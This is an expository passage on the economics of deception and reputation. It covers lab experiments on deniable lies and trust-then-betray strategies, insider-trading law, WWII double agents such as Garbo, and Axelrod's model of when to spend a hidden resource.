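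Deniable lies mostly escaped punishment. Managers with a fixed investor who used the Deniable Lie strategy earned an average of 203 tokens a period, compared with 172 for the other liars. With changing investors, the strategy brought no clear advantage.

Investors could have caught some of these managers by counting blank cards. If a manager announces two stars whenever she has fewer than three, a blank card follows 57% of her two-star announcements, compared with 33% for an honest manager. Investors who distrusted anyone with at least six blanks after ten such announcements would catch about 56% of these liars and wrongly accuse about 8% of honest managers. But Tergiman and Villeval found that investors reacted when a card proved an announcement false, with little sign that they reacted to a run of blanks after two-star announcements or to managers who announced high numbers suspiciously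 often.

In an earlier version of the paper, circulated under the same title (Tergiman and Villeval, 2019), some investors could choose between two managers. This competition didn't make managers lie less, and without reputation it led them to tell more of the riskier lies. It did help investors who dealt with the same two managers throughout, partly because they could punish a liar by investing with her rival rather than by not investing at all.

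### Counting the lies that come to light

Counting only exposed lies would overstate how much reputation improved honesty in this experiment. Based on the managers' announcements, the card would expose a lie in about 14% of periods with changing investors and just under 3% with a fixed one. Exposed lies therefore fell by about 80%, while false announcements fell by only 40%. The card exposed roughly a quarter of the lies told to changing investors, but fewer than a tenth of those told to a fixed one.

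A fall in the number of caught lies may mean that people are lying less or that they are lying more carefully. Comparisons between markets have the same problem, because the number of proven lies will understate lying by more in a market with strong reputations than in one with none.

Tergiman and Villeval cite a study by Egan and colleagues, who found that about 7% of financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015 had a record of misconduct, and about a quarter of those were repeat offenders. These figures cover only misconduct that came to light, so they don't measure how common deniable misconduct was.

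Counting wrong forecasts instead of proven lies doesn't solve this. Suppose a manipulator in the share-tipping example makes 100 calls. She lies in 50 of them, and 50 turn out wrong. The two totals match only because ten of her honest calls were mistaken and ten of her lies came true. An honest adviser would have made 20 wrong calls without lying. A long record can therefore help investors identify a manipulator, but it can't show them which calls were lies.

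Better measurement requires evidence of what the adviser knew or believed when she spoke. In the experiment, the researchers could look at the cards. Auditors can sometimes get similar evidence from a firm's internal forecasts, which is why Tergiman and Villeval recommend stronger auditing. An adviser's own trades can also be revealing, because an adviser who sells a share while telling clients to buy it seems to think less of it than she claims.

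### An adviser who sold what it recommended

The US Supreme Court considered such trades in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The company published a monthly investment report with about 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions in 1960, it bought shares shortly before recommending them for long-term investment. Each time, the share price and trading volume rose within a few days of the recommendation, and the company then sold its shares at a profit. It did not tell subscribers about these trades.

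The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, asked the courts to make the company disclose such trades. The lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the company meant to harm its clients or that they had lost money. The company argued that it had believed its advice to be sound. The Supreme Court ruled for the SEC and held that the agency did not have to prove intent to harm or actual harm.

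The case doesn't prove that the recommendations were lies. The company had bought beforehand, so it could profit from the jump in price even if it sincerely thought the shares were good long-term investments. Benabou and Laroque's adviser, by contrast, trades only after she speaks and gains by misleading people. Either way, subscribers face an adviser who profits from moving the price, and they can't tell from the results alone whether the adviser believed the advice. The SEC could establish the conflict of interest from the trades without settling that question.

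Benabou and Laroque similarly write that when the public can't easily verify whether insiders are truthful, restrictions on insiders' trading may be needed to protect the information in prices. In the break-even rule, such restrictions reduce g, the gain from a lie. An adviser who can't trade, directly or through somebody else, earns nothing by moving the price, so it matters less that her lies are hard to detect.

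Disclosure is a milder remedy, but it creates new opportunities to mislead. Gelsomini models a small trader who must publish each trade after making it. If investors believe that she often has inside information, the news that she has bought will raise the price. She can therefore buy at random when she knows nothing, publish the purchase and sell at the higher price. Her disclosure is true but misleads investors about what she knows. In his model, traders who seldom have inside information are more likely to bluff this way, while those who often have it do better by protecting the credibility of their disclosures.

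A US rule makes company officers and directors give up any profit from reversing a trade within six months. Gelsomini finds that the rule stops the bluffing, because a bluffer has to reverse her trade to make money. The rule can also block useful trades. If investors overreact to an informed trader's purchase, she would normally sell some of her shares, and news of that sale would bring the price closer to the share's true value.

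## Wartime double agents and the timing of a deception

In the share-tipping example, every round is worth about the same to the adviser, but in a war one event may matter more than all the others combined. An intelligence service that controls an agent the enemy trusts must decide whether to use that trust now or save it for a more important event. If it waits, the enemy may find out who controls the agent before then.

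### Trust built on true reports

During the Second World War, MI5, the British security service, caught German spies in Britain and persuaded some of them to work for it. These agents kept reporting to the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, but the British decided what they reported. Masterman, an Oxford don, chaired the committee that approved their messages. He wrote the official report on this work in the summer of 1945 and later published it as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972).

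As far as Masterman knew, earlier armies had usually used a double agent for one short-lived trick. The British ran theirs for years and delayed most of the gains. He compares this to owning shares in a doubtful gold mine. The owner can take a small profit when the price rises, but can make a fortune only by holding on and risking everything.

At first, running a double agent meant giving the Abwehr some true information, because he had to answer its questions. An agent who claimed to know about aircraft couldn't ignore a question about them. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee (XX in Roman numerals, a double cross) met every week to weigh what each true answer would give away against what the agent might later achieve. Masterman says the harm was usually modest, because many agents established themselves without revealing anything especially secret.

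MI5 also kept the agents' stories as close to the truth as it could. If the Abwehr asked for a report on factories in Wolverhampton, the agent went there and looked around as cautiously as a real spy would, or somebody went in his place. Masterman advised that a lie needs "a firm foundation of previous truth".

Most senders have to guess how far the receiver trusts them, but the British could read the Abwehr's messages, which showed that Berlin was receiving the agents' information and believed it. According to HistoryNet, this evidence had persuaded the British by July 1942 that they controlled the whole German spy network in Britain. Until then they had assumed that other spies were at large who could contradict their agents. They had therefore overestimated q, the chance of detection in the break-even rule, and Masterman thinks this made them miss opportunities to deceive.

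The way the Abwehr worked made detection even less likely. Any of its officers could recruit and run an agent, and the officer's prestige, and presumably his income, depended on how good that agent seemed. When somebody in Berlin doubted a double agent, the officer running him would go to almost any lengths to defend him.

Germany ran captured agents too. In 1942 it arrested members of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network in western Europe, and used their radios to send messages to Moscow. Like the British, the Germans had to decide how much truth to give away, but they never used the network for a deception on the scale of Britain's in 1944.

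### Garbo and the Normandy landings

The most successful of the British agents had never been a genuine German spy. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who hated Nazism, offered the British his services three times in 1941, and they turned him away each time. He then convinced German intelligence in Madrid that he was a pro-Nazi official on his way to London. Instead he went to Lisbon, where he used a guidebook and reference books to make up reports that he pretended to send from England. He told the Germans that some men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, and they don't seem to have noticed anything odd.

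Pujol reached London in April 1942 and became Agent Garbo. He and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of 27 sub-agents (28 in another MI5 account), each with a life story. They wrote 315 letters, averaging 2,000 words, and continued to write them after they began using radio in August 1943. According to The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations*, one subject was an imaginary network of caves in southern England.

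Some of Garbo's best reports were true. Shortly before the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, one of his sub-agents reported that a convoy had left the river Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to help the Germans. They apologized for the delay and called his last reports "magnificent". Garbo got credit for an important secret after it had lost its military value, much as an eBay seller could build a good score through cheap transactions.

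In January 1944 the Germans told Garbo that they expected an invasion of Europe and were relying on him for news of it. Over 500 radio messages passed between him and Madrid before the landings. The Allies planned to land in Normandy but wanted the Germans to expect the main attack further north, in the Pas de Calais. Garbo's network and other double agents therefore reported on a fictitious army group in Kent and Essex, with 150,000 men in eleven divisions.

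The plan included another true report that would come too late. On 5 June, Garbo told the Germans to listen for an urgent message at three the next morning, when he would report that troops were about to leave for France. The German operator missed the appointment. Garbo complained bitterly, and the Germans thought him more reliable than ever because he had evidently tried to warn them.

He sent his most important lie on 9 June, three days after the landings began. He reported that the army group in south-east England had not moved and that Normandy was a diversion to help the coming attack on the Pas de Calais. The Germans kept two armoured and nineteen infantry divisions there throughout July and August. MI5 adds that the German commander, Gerd von Rundstedt, overruled a proposal by Erwin Rommel to move divisions from the Pas de Calais to Normandy.

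Garbo kept his reputation with the Germans after lying about a landing at Calais. On 29 July, they told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross. A lie about an enemy's plans is deniable because the enemy may have changed them. When no army landed at Calais, the Germans could conclude that the Allies had changed their plans after doing well in Normandy.

Garbo's contribution to this is harder to judge. Hitler had expected a landing near Calais all along, so the lie only had to maintain his mistaken belief. CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies* credits the double agents with an important contribution to holding the German 15th Army near Calais, but notes that hundreds of special forces teams also helped delay German troops trying to reach Normandy from elsewhere in France. Most of the evidence comes from the side that carried out the deception, but the British did have decoded messages as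 evidence that the German high command believed the story. Google Arts & Culture shows one of them.

### A resource that its owner can lose by using it

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, turned the choice the British faced into a mathematical problem. He treated a trusted double agent as a resource, like a broken enemy code or a secret weapon. The owner will probably reveal the resource by using it, but may lose it while waiting to use it.

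The break-even rule compares a lie with permanent honesty. Axelrod assumes that the owner means to deceive sooner or later, and asks when. The answer depends mainly on four things:

- The stake, s, is how much the present event is worth. The owner knows today's stake, but for later events she knows only how likely each possible stake is.
- The gain multiplier, m, is how many times the stake she wins by using the resource.
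- Survival after use, S, is the chance that she can use the resource again next time if she uses it now.
- The risk of loss while waiting is the chance that the resource is gone by next time even though she didn't use it. P is the chance that it survives the wait.

Axelrod illustrates the problem with a die. The resource's owner rolls it, and the number is the stake. If she holds back, she loses that number and rolls again. If she uses her resource, she wins twice the number and the game ends. Here m is 2, S is zero, and at first there is no risk of loss while waiting.

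If she always uses the resource on the first roll, she wins 7 on average. If she waits for at least a three, then in six rolls that show each number once, she wins 36 by using the resource on 3, 4, 5 and 6 and loses 3 by holding back on 1 and 2. Her net gain is 33 over four completed games, or 8.25 a game. If she waits for at least a four, she wins 30 and loses 6 over three games, or 8 a game.

Now suppose that each time she holds back, she has a 50% chance of losing the resource, which also ends the game. If she waits for a three, then in six such rolls, four games end because she uses the resource and one ends because she loses it. The same 33 is now spread over five games, an average of only 6.60 each, so she does better to settle for a two.

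| Lowest number at which she uses the resource | Average winnings, no risk while waiting | Average winnings, 50% risk while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 7.80 | **7.09** |
| 3 | **8.25** | 6.60 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 5.33 |
| 5 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 6 | −3.00 | −0.86 |

### Why the best rule is a threshold

Let V be what the resource is worth before the owner knows the next stake, if she uses it as well as she can. Using it now brings her ms, plus whatever she can still expect from it if it survives. Holding back costs her s, but gives the resource a better chance of surviving. She should therefore use it when

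(m + 1)s ≥ δ(P − S)V

The left side grows with today's stake. The right side is what she puts at risk by using the resource now, and today's stake doesn't affect it. So if using the resource is worthwhile at one stake, it is worthwhile at every higher one, and the best plan is to wait until the stake reaches a chosen threshold.

When δ is 1, the rule gives the same answers as the table. Without risk, 3s must be at least 8.25, so s must be at least 2.75, and the lowest qualifying number is three. With a 50% risk, 3s must be at least half of 7.09, so s must be at least 1.18, and a two is enough.

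Axelrod proves that a threshold is best in this type of model, but not in a broader class where one event can make another more likely. If a large battle this month makes a far larger one likely next month, the owner may do better to use her agent in a skirmish than in the large battle, because the skirmish gives her no reason to expect anything bigger soon.

He also assumes that the stakes do not depend on what the owner does, and that she cares only about her average winnings. In the die game, someone with little money might go broke while waiting for a good roll. A country close to defeat has the same reason to use its agents early.

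### Rare events and risky waits

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to attacks that exploit unknown flaws in an opponent's software, and compared these attacks with double agents. They call a resource's survival after use "Stealth" and its survival while waiting "Persistence". In their version, there is no penalty for holding back, and the gain from using the resource equals the stake.

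Stealth and Persistence both make a resource more valuable, but they have opposite effects on when to use it. Axelrod and Iliev calculated the best threshold for using a resource when stakes range from one to six and the discount factor is 0.9. With Persistence at 0.8, the best threshold fell from three to one as Stealth rose from 0.1 to 0.7, because an owner who can probably use the resource again has less reason to save it. When they kept Stealth at half of Persistence, the threshold rose from one to four as Persistence rose from 0.1 to 1.

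The best time to use an agent also depends on how widely the stakes vary. Suppose an agent is certain to be exposed if his controllers use him, and has a 95% chance of surviving each round in which they don't. If the stakes range from 1 to 6 and the controllers don't discount the future, they should use him when the stake is 5 or 6. If the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, they should wait for 32, even though they then have a one in five chance of losing him before it comes up. The Normandy landings, like the 32, were a much larger stake than most.

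Waiting is riskier when important events are rare. An agent with an 80% chance of surviving a year has a 98% chance of lasting until next month's battle. If important events come once in five years, he has a 33% chance of lasting until the next one. Axelrod notes that countries at peace therefore have a reason to use such resources on lesser matters, such as misleading an opponent about which weapons to buy.

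Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to several real cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The worm also stopped the control panel from showing that the centrifuges' speed had changed. Its Persistence was low because it relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which somebody might soon have repaired, and its Stealth was high because it was hard to notice once it was running. Both conditions favour early use, and its makers apparently used it as soon as they could.

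By contrast, Axelrod and Iliev judge that China should have saved its halt to rare-earth exports for a more important dispute than the one with Japan in 2010. China supplied 97% of the world's exports and could probably have kept that power for years if it hadn't used it. The halt got a detained Chinese captain released within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere.

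These cases are weak tests of the model because the researchers estimated the stakes after they knew what each government had done, and estimates made that way can fit almost any timing. For instance, they explain a hasty Iranian cyberattack on the oil company Saudi Aramco by supposing that Iran thought the stakes were high.

### Keeping the stakes even

The model also accounts for differences between encounters, which the break-even rule ignores. Suppose the dealer earns 10 a month from honest trade, δ is 0.9 and detection is certain. If she could gain 10 by lying in any month, she would never do it, because exposure would cost her 90. Now suppose she could gain 200 by lying in one month out of twenty, and nothing in the others. The average temptation is still 10 a month, but she lies when the large opportunity comes, because her future is worth only about 124, even counting the chance of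 a similar opportunity later.

Axelrod suggests that treaty writers can use this. If two armies withdraw in stages of roughly equal importance, neither side reaches a moment when a surprise is worth more than the rest of the agreement.

When the stakes stay constant, they discourage betrayal only if a person gains something by staying loyal. A criminal with a secret way to steal credit card numbers earns nothing by leaving it unused, and he has no bigger opportunity to wait for. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that he should use it immediately and for as long as it works.

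### The pressure to use an agent too soon

People in the same government weighed the stakes differently. Masterman writes that any naval officer would have pressed to use an agent immediately if it might save a ship or sink a submarine. The officer would not suffer if the agent was then useless to the army a year later. MI5 had no battles of its own to fight, so it could compare the services' claims more impartially. Its officers also resisted giving up agents they had spent years establishing.

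The British didn't always succeed. Masterman describes a case in which they gave up the double-agent side of an operation in order to collect intelligence from inside the enemy's organisation. They got useful information for a very short time and lost an agent who had great promise for the Normandy deception.

The British also gained something while they held back, unlike the player in the die game. They learned what the Abwehr was planning from the questions it asked, and when it stopped asking about beach defences, they could infer that Germany had given up on invading. New German spies sometimes arrived with instructions to contact an agent whom MI5 already controlled. The Germans also sent their supposed agents about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945, which helped pay for the double-agent system.

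These benefits made waiting more attractive, but the British could still have lost Garbo before the landings. According to the National Archives, his wife Araceli, who had helped him set up the deception in Lisbon, came to be seen as the biggest threat to it. In the model, such a danger is part of the risk of loss while waiting, even though it doesn't depend on how well the enemy checks the agent's reports.

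Masterman's officers also had to put their agents in the right place before they knew where or when they would need them. An agent who was to report from Aberdeen in August needed a plausible reason to move there in April. Axelrod similarly says that the stakes should reflect both how important an event is and how useful the resource would be in it, since a trick that involves tanks is worth little in an air battle.

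### Surprise with and without deception

One success can't show how often deception works. Historians who compared many past attacks found that attackers achieved surprise more often when they used deception.

Part of the difference may come from which cases historians can include. A failed deception may leave no trace, because the victim never noticed it and the planners had no reason to write about it. Suppose attackers tried deception 100 times and achieved surprise 60 times. If historians recorded every success but only five of the 40 failures, the success rate would appear to be 92%.

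Commanders also choose when to deceive. One who has time to prepare a deception probably also has time to hide his troops and pick a good moment to attack, which would help him achieve surprise anyway. False alarms make the effect of deception even harder to isolate, because a defender who has put his troops on alert several times for nothing may ignore the next warning, whether the attacker arranged the earlier alarms or postponed his attack. The historical record is consistent with deception being very effective, but it is hard to tell from it how much deception adds to careful planning.

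### A victim who does not think ahead

Axelrod's model leaves out the victim's reasoning. It uses the same gain multiplier at every stake, as if the victim trusted the agent equally on a quiet day and on the eve of an invasion. But if the victim knew that a controlled agent would tell the truth on rolls of one and two and lie on rolls of three or more, he could believe the agent when little was at stake and disregard him when a lot was. The owner would then gain nothing by waiting. Modeling a victim who expects betrayal at the decisive moment requires two players, and Axelrod and Iliev leave that extension to future research.

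The Germans had grounds for suspicion. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 1)*, an article on a history blog, asks why the British let Garbo transmit so much, when any competent interception service would have located a real spy who transmitted that much. A German analyst could have asked how Garbo remained free. But the Abwehr officers who knew his work best had the least to gain from asking, and his story agreed with what Hitler already thought.

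Axelrod suspected that such failures are common. If so, he argued, leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. The sociologist Erving Goffman had written that when the stakes are high enough, it can seem that nothing ought to be trusted. Axelrod disagreed, arguing that something has to be trusted even then. Even if Rundstedt had disregarded every report from England, he would still have had to decide where to keep his divisions.

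## A sender who may be a friend or an enemy

At first, much of what the Germans sent to Moscow over the captured Red Orchestra radios was accurate and important. Soviet intelligence knew that the Germans could locate transmitters, so it had to allow for the possibility that a good report might come from an enemy preparing a lie. The victim in Axelrod's model never considers this. *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) recounts that the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, pretended to cooperate with the Gestapo but got a message to Moscow that the Germans controlled the radios. Most receivers get no such message and have to judge a sender by her record.

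### Telling the truth in order to lie later

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a receiver who doesn't know the sender's motives. A friend wants him to act well and an enemy wants him to act badly. Claiming to be a friend is easy, and an enemy would do it too, so a sender can only become credible by being useful. She gives accurate and valuable information for a while, and the receiver comes to rely on her. If she is an enemy, she may at some point benefit from using that trust to deceive him.

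The dealer in the break-even rule stays honest because she profits from honest trade. An enemy has no such reason, since each accurate report helps the person she wants to harm. She reports accurately only because it makes a later lie more effective.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes a waiter called Vincent who used the method on large parties. When the first guest ordered, Vincent would say that the dish was not at its best that evening and suggest a cheaper one. After he had apparently acted against his own interest, the party would order the expensive wine he recommended.

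Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how to manage an intelligence source over time, note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in the equilibria of such models. Sobel argues that the need to earn trust through conduct also helps explain why people form long relationships without binding contracts.

### A small doubt in a game with a known end

Under the break-even rule, honesty unravels from the last period backwards if both sides know when the relationship will end. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small doubt about a player's type is enough to prevent this unravelling.

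Their example is a company with shops in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and the company accepts the competition or starts a price war. A price war costs the company more than accepting, so it wouldn't fight in the last town. The last rival knows this and opens a shop. Fighting in the next-to-last town would therefore achieve nothing, and the same argument applies to every earlier town. Selten, who devised the game, called this the chain-store paradox, because one would expect the company to fight early rivals to frighten off later ones.

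Kreps and Wilson add a small chance that the company's owner enjoys price wars. An ordinary owner now has a reason to fight, because giving way once would prove that he is ordinary. Suppose a rival gains 0.5 if the owner gives way and loses 0.5 if he fights, and rivals initially think there is a 10% chance that he enjoys fighting. Every rival then stays away until three towns are left, whether the company started with ten towns or a thousand. If the chance is 1%, they stay away until six are left.

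Similar arithmetic applies to a dealer who will sell one car to each of 20 buyers in turn and then retire. Suppose everyone knows this, each buyer can see her record, and every lie comes to light after the sale. There is a 10% chance she is an honest type. Each buyer buys only if he thinks the chance of an honest sale is at least one half.

An opportunist will certainly lie to the last buyer, so that buyer buys only if the seller's reputation is at least 50%. A reputation of 25% is enough for the buyer before him if an opportunist is honest with that buyer one time in three. The chance of an honest sale is then 25% plus a third of 75%, or 50%. An honest sale raises her reputation to the 50% she needs for the last sale. The required reputation halves with each additional sale left, to 12.5% with three left and 6.25% with four. Her initial 10% is therefore enough for the first 17 sales.

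She is certain to be honest in the first 16 sales, even if a lie would bring in five times as much as an honest sale and she doesn't discount the future. She can tell the same lie later, and by waiting she collects the profit on the honest sales in between. In the seventeenth sale she starts to lie some of the time.

The dealer wants to pass for an honest type for as long as she can, because buyers' trust brings her a profit even when she is honest. Ettinger and Jehiel point out that an enemy, by contrast, gains nothing from being permanently mistaken for a friend. She wants the receiver to trust her only until the moment comes to exploit that trust, and a receiver who understands this will grow more suspicious as that moment approaches.

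### How anticipation reduces what a lie earns

We can use the payoffs in Ettinger and Jehiel's game to calculate how much an enemy loses from this suspicion. In each period, the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The sender sees it and reports 0 or 1. The receiver then names any number between 0 and 1 and does better the closer it is to the truth. Afterwards he learns whether the report was true.

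The distance d between the report and the receiver's number measures how far he distrusts the sender. His loss is the square of his distance from the truth, multiplied by the weight of the period, and an enemy earns exactly what the receiver loses. With these payoffs, his best choice of d is the probability that the report is false. If he hears "1" and thinks there is a 20% chance it is a lie, he should say 0.8. Before weighting, an enemy then earns 0.04 if her report was true and 0.64 if it was false.

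In general, an enemy earns d² times the period's weight by telling the truth and (1 − d)² times the weight by lying. A receiver who catches her in a lie knows she is an enemy and says ½ from then on, so she earns a quarter of each later period's weight, whatever she reports.

Suppose there are only two periods and the second counts five times as much as the first. Half of all senders are friends, who always tell the truth.

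Not all enemies would wait until the second report to lie. If they did, receivers would fully believe the first report, and an enemy would earn nothing from it. Receivers would also know that half of the second reports were false, so they would say ½, and an enemy's big lie would earn her only a quarter of 5, or 1.25. If she instead lied in the first report, she would earn 1 from a receiver who fully trusted her, and then a quarter of 5 after her exposure, for a total of 2.25.

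Enemies would not all lie in the first period either. If they did, receivers would say ½ in that period, and an enemy who lied would earn 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5. But anyone who told the truth would look like a friend, so a single enemy who waited to lie would earn 0.25 + 5 = 5.25.

In equilibrium, then, some enemies lie at once and others wait, and both must earn the same. Let x be the share who lie at once. A first report is false with probability x/2. Among senders whose first report was true, the share who are enemies, and who will now lie, is (1 − x)/(2 − x). The receiver sets d equal to these probabilities, so the two plans earn

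- lying at once: (1 − x/2)² + 5/4
- waiting: (x/2)² + 5/(2 − x)²

These are equal when x is about 0.37.

| | First report | Second report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's distrust (d) | 0.18 | 0.39 | |
| Enemy who lies at once earns | 0.66 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Enemy who waits earns | 0.03 | 1.88 | 1.91 |

If receivers ignored every report, an enemy would earn a quarter of the total weight of 6, or 1.5. If they believed every sender they hadn't yet caught lying, she could earn 5 by waiting. Trust could therefore be worth 3.5 to her, but because receivers expect some enemies to wait, she gets only about 0.4 of it.

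Raising the stakes of the second period doesn't help an enemy much, because more enemies would wait to lie and receivers would respond by trusting the second report less. Lying at once can never earn her more than 1 plus a quarter of the second period's weight, and it has to be as profitable as waiting. Her reputation therefore can't bring her more than 0.75 above what she would earn if nobody believed her, however important the second period is. If that period counted 50 times as much as the first, her reputation would bring her 0.68.

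The limit disappears once friends make up more than about 67% of senders. All enemies then wait to lie, because receivers still have good reason to believe a sender with a clean record. When 80% of senders are friends, an enemy earns 3.2 by waiting and 2.25 by lying at once.

Suspicion also hurts friends and receivers. With equal numbers of friends and enemies, when a friend who has told the truth before tells it again when it matters most, the receiver still thinks there is a 39% chance that she is lying. The receiver earns 4.65 out of a possible 6 on average, only slightly more than the 4.5 he could get by ignoring everybody.

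### The experiment in Paris

Ettinger and Jehiel tested whether people reason this way. The version of their study published in 2021 covers 417 participants, mostly students, in 23 laboratory sessions. All participants knew from the start that the game had 20 periods and that the fifth counted five times as much as any other.

In a standard session, eight people were senders and ten were receivers. Two computers played the friends and always told the truth. The human senders were paid as enemies, but the receivers weren't told this. Pairs stayed together for all 20 periods of a game. The computer then formed new pairs, and each participant played the whole game five times. Ten sessions produced 500 plays.

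The human senders could choose when to lie but not how often, because the computer gave each of them a quota of 9, 10 or 11 lies that they had to use up. Receivers knew that 20% of senders were computers and that the human senders lied half the time on average.

Equilibrium in this game works as it does with two periods. An enemy must be equally willing to tell her first lie in any of the first five periods, which implies that about 14% of enemies should tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth period, but 28% of the human senders did so.

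They also earned more by it, averaging 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who had lied earlier. A sender whom nobody believed would expect to earn 225 points (one unit in the game was worth 100), and in equilibrium both groups would have earned about 238. Even the early liars did much better than that, presumably because receivers made other mistakes.

So many people waited to lie that, after four true reports, the sender was more likely to be a human about to lie than a computer. This can't happen in equilibrium. If receivers knew a report was more likely false than true, they would bet against it, and an enemy would do better to tell the truth.

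Receivers who had not yet caught the sender lying chose numbers an average of 0.33 away from her report in the first period and about 0.29 away in the fifth. They trusted her about as much in the decisive period as in the one before. In the earlier periods they had been, if anything, slightly too suspicious.

After catching a lie, they reacted much as the theory predicts. Their average distance from the report rose to 0.475, close to the 0.5 of someone who ignores it.

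### Receivers who expect a constant rate of lying

Ettinger and Jehiel explain these results by supposing that many receivers knew human senders lied half the time but wrongly assumed that this rate held in every period, whatever had happened before and however much was at stake.

Such a receiver updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, but he wrongly assumes that an enemy has a 50% chance of lying in each period, so every true report halves the odds that he is facing one. After four true reports, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the sender is an enemy and a 10% chance that her next report is a lie. A careful receiver also grows more trusting over the first four periods, but he knows that any enemy who hasn't lied by then has been waiting to lie in the fifth.

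| Period | Chance of a lie, careful receiver in equilibrium | Chance of a lie, receiver who expects a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 8% | 17% |
| 5 (decisive) | 35% | 10% |

The two receivers are hard to tell apart for the first four periods. They differ sharply only when the answer matters most, after an enemy has gained the trust she wanted.

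In the two-period game, this mistake would make waiting very profitable for an enemy. A receiver who expected enemies to lie half the time in each period would put the chance of a lie at 25% in the first period and, after a true report, 17% in the second. The enemy would earn about 3.53 by waiting and 1.81 by lying at once.

Ettinger and Jehiel built a model in which three quarters of senders and three quarters of receivers reason coarsely like this, and the rest reason carefully. A coarse sender doesn't see that her reports affect how much the receiver will trust her later, so she lies at random. A careful sender always waits until the fifth period to lie. A few coarse senders will do the same by chance, so the model predicts that 27% of human senders will follow this plan. It also predicts that senders who follow it will earn 371 points over the first five periods, close to the 361 they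 earned in the experiment.

In this model, careful receivers imitate the coarse ones for four periods so that a careful sender doesn't realize they are careful. In the fifth period, they stop believing her.

Many of the real receivers fit one of these descriptions. In 212 plays, the receiver heard four true reports and the sender was either a computer or a human who then lied in the fifth period. In 57% of these plays, the receiver grew steadily more trusting through the fifth period. In 24%, he grew more trusting for four periods and then drew back. Receivers who drew back could expect to earn 695 points over the five periods, compared with 615 for those who didn't.

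Three quarters is a rough figure. Ettinger and Jehiel chose it partly because it reproduced the share of senders who waited, so that match does not test the model. Using a different statistical method, they estimated that 58% of receivers were coarse. When they allowed for a third group who never trusted anybody, they estimated that 55% were coarse, 30% were careful and 15% were in the third group.

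They also considered a rival explanation, that people differ in how many steps ahead they think. A sender who thinks one step ahead waits and then lies. A receiver who expects this bets everything against the fifth report, and a sender who foresees this bet tells the truth in the fifth period. But almost no human sender told the truth in all of the first five periods, and receivers did not bet everything against the fifth report.

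### Changing the odds, the stakes and the ending

Ettinger and Jehiel ran further sessions in which they changed one feature of the game at a time.

| Sessions | Senders who waited and then lied in period 5 | Prediction in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 14% |
| One sender in ten is a computer, instead of two | 25% | 7.5% |
| Period 5 counts ten times as much | 19% | 18% |
| Receivers know what human senders want | 19% | 14% |
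| The game ends after period 5 | 5% | 14% |

When computers are rarer, a clean record is worth less to an enemy, so fewer enemies should wait until the fifth period to lie, but the share who waited hardly changed. When the fifth period counts for more, the share should rise, but it fell. It ended at 19%, almost exactly the predicted level. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that a period worth ten times as much as the others attracted receivers' attention, and that senders expected this.

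Being told what the human senders wanted did not protect receivers at first. In the first round, senders who waited for the fifth period earned an average of 375 points over the first five periods, compared with 298 for the others. In the second round, the averages were 386 and 257. Over the last three rounds, there was no significant difference.

Much of this change came from receivers who had been deceived once. In the fifth period, 57% of receivers who had already met a sender who waited and then lied became more cautious, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. Experience mattered in the standard sessions too, where the figures for the last two rounds were 30% and 3%. But receivers in those sessions had to work out the sender's motives themselves, and the share who grew steadily more trusting through the fifth period was the same in the last round as in the first two.

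People therefore seem to learn to anticipate deception, and they learn faster if they know what the other side wants. Ettinger and Jehiel argue that deception of this kind can still benefit the deceiver outside the laboratory, because inexperienced people keep replacing experienced ones. The waiter Vincent, for example, served a new party every evening.

Neither equilibrium nor the model with coarse players explains what happened in the sessions that ended with the decisive period. In equilibrium, leaving out the last 15 periods makes no difference, since an enemy tells her first lie in one of the first five periods and earns a quarter of the weight in each period after that. But only 5% of senders waited until the fifth period to lie, close to the 3% expected if they had tossed a coin each time. Receivers were also more suspicious. Ettinger and Jehiel thought senders might have been less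 ready to count on naive receivers when the decisive period was also the last.

### What the quota may have changed

The quota of lies makes the standard sessions less like ordinary life. A sender who must tell about ten truths anyway gives up little by telling four of them at the start. She also can't choose to be honest throughout, so the experiment measures when people lie but not whether they would lie without a quota.

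Few senders waited in the sessions that ended after five periods, possibly because those sessions had no quota. But the 2016 version of the study also describes sessions in which senders played all 20 periods and could lie as often as they liked. These senders behaved much like those with a quota, which makes it more likely that the early ending was responsible. Nearly all the senders in the 20-period sessions without a quota lied at least once, although many earlier experiments had found people reluctant to lie. The researchers thought this might be because one player's gain was always the other's loss.

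The quota may have affected receivers more. The experimenters told them that human senders lied half the time, and the coarse receivers misused this average. Without it, receivers might have thought harder about what an enemy would do in the fifth period, or might have had no idea where to start. Ettinger and Jehiel defend the design by saying that people usually know roughly how often others lie, but not when.

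The players in the experiment also faced less uncertainty than people usually do, in two ways. A single false report proved that the sender was an enemy, because the computers never made mistakes. If the evidence had been noisy, she could have passed off a lie as an error. Both players also knew in advance which period was decisive, whereas the British double agents' controllers, like the owner in Axelrod's threshold rule, had to wait without knowing when the largest stake would come. A victim who doesn't know this either can't wait until then to become suspicious.

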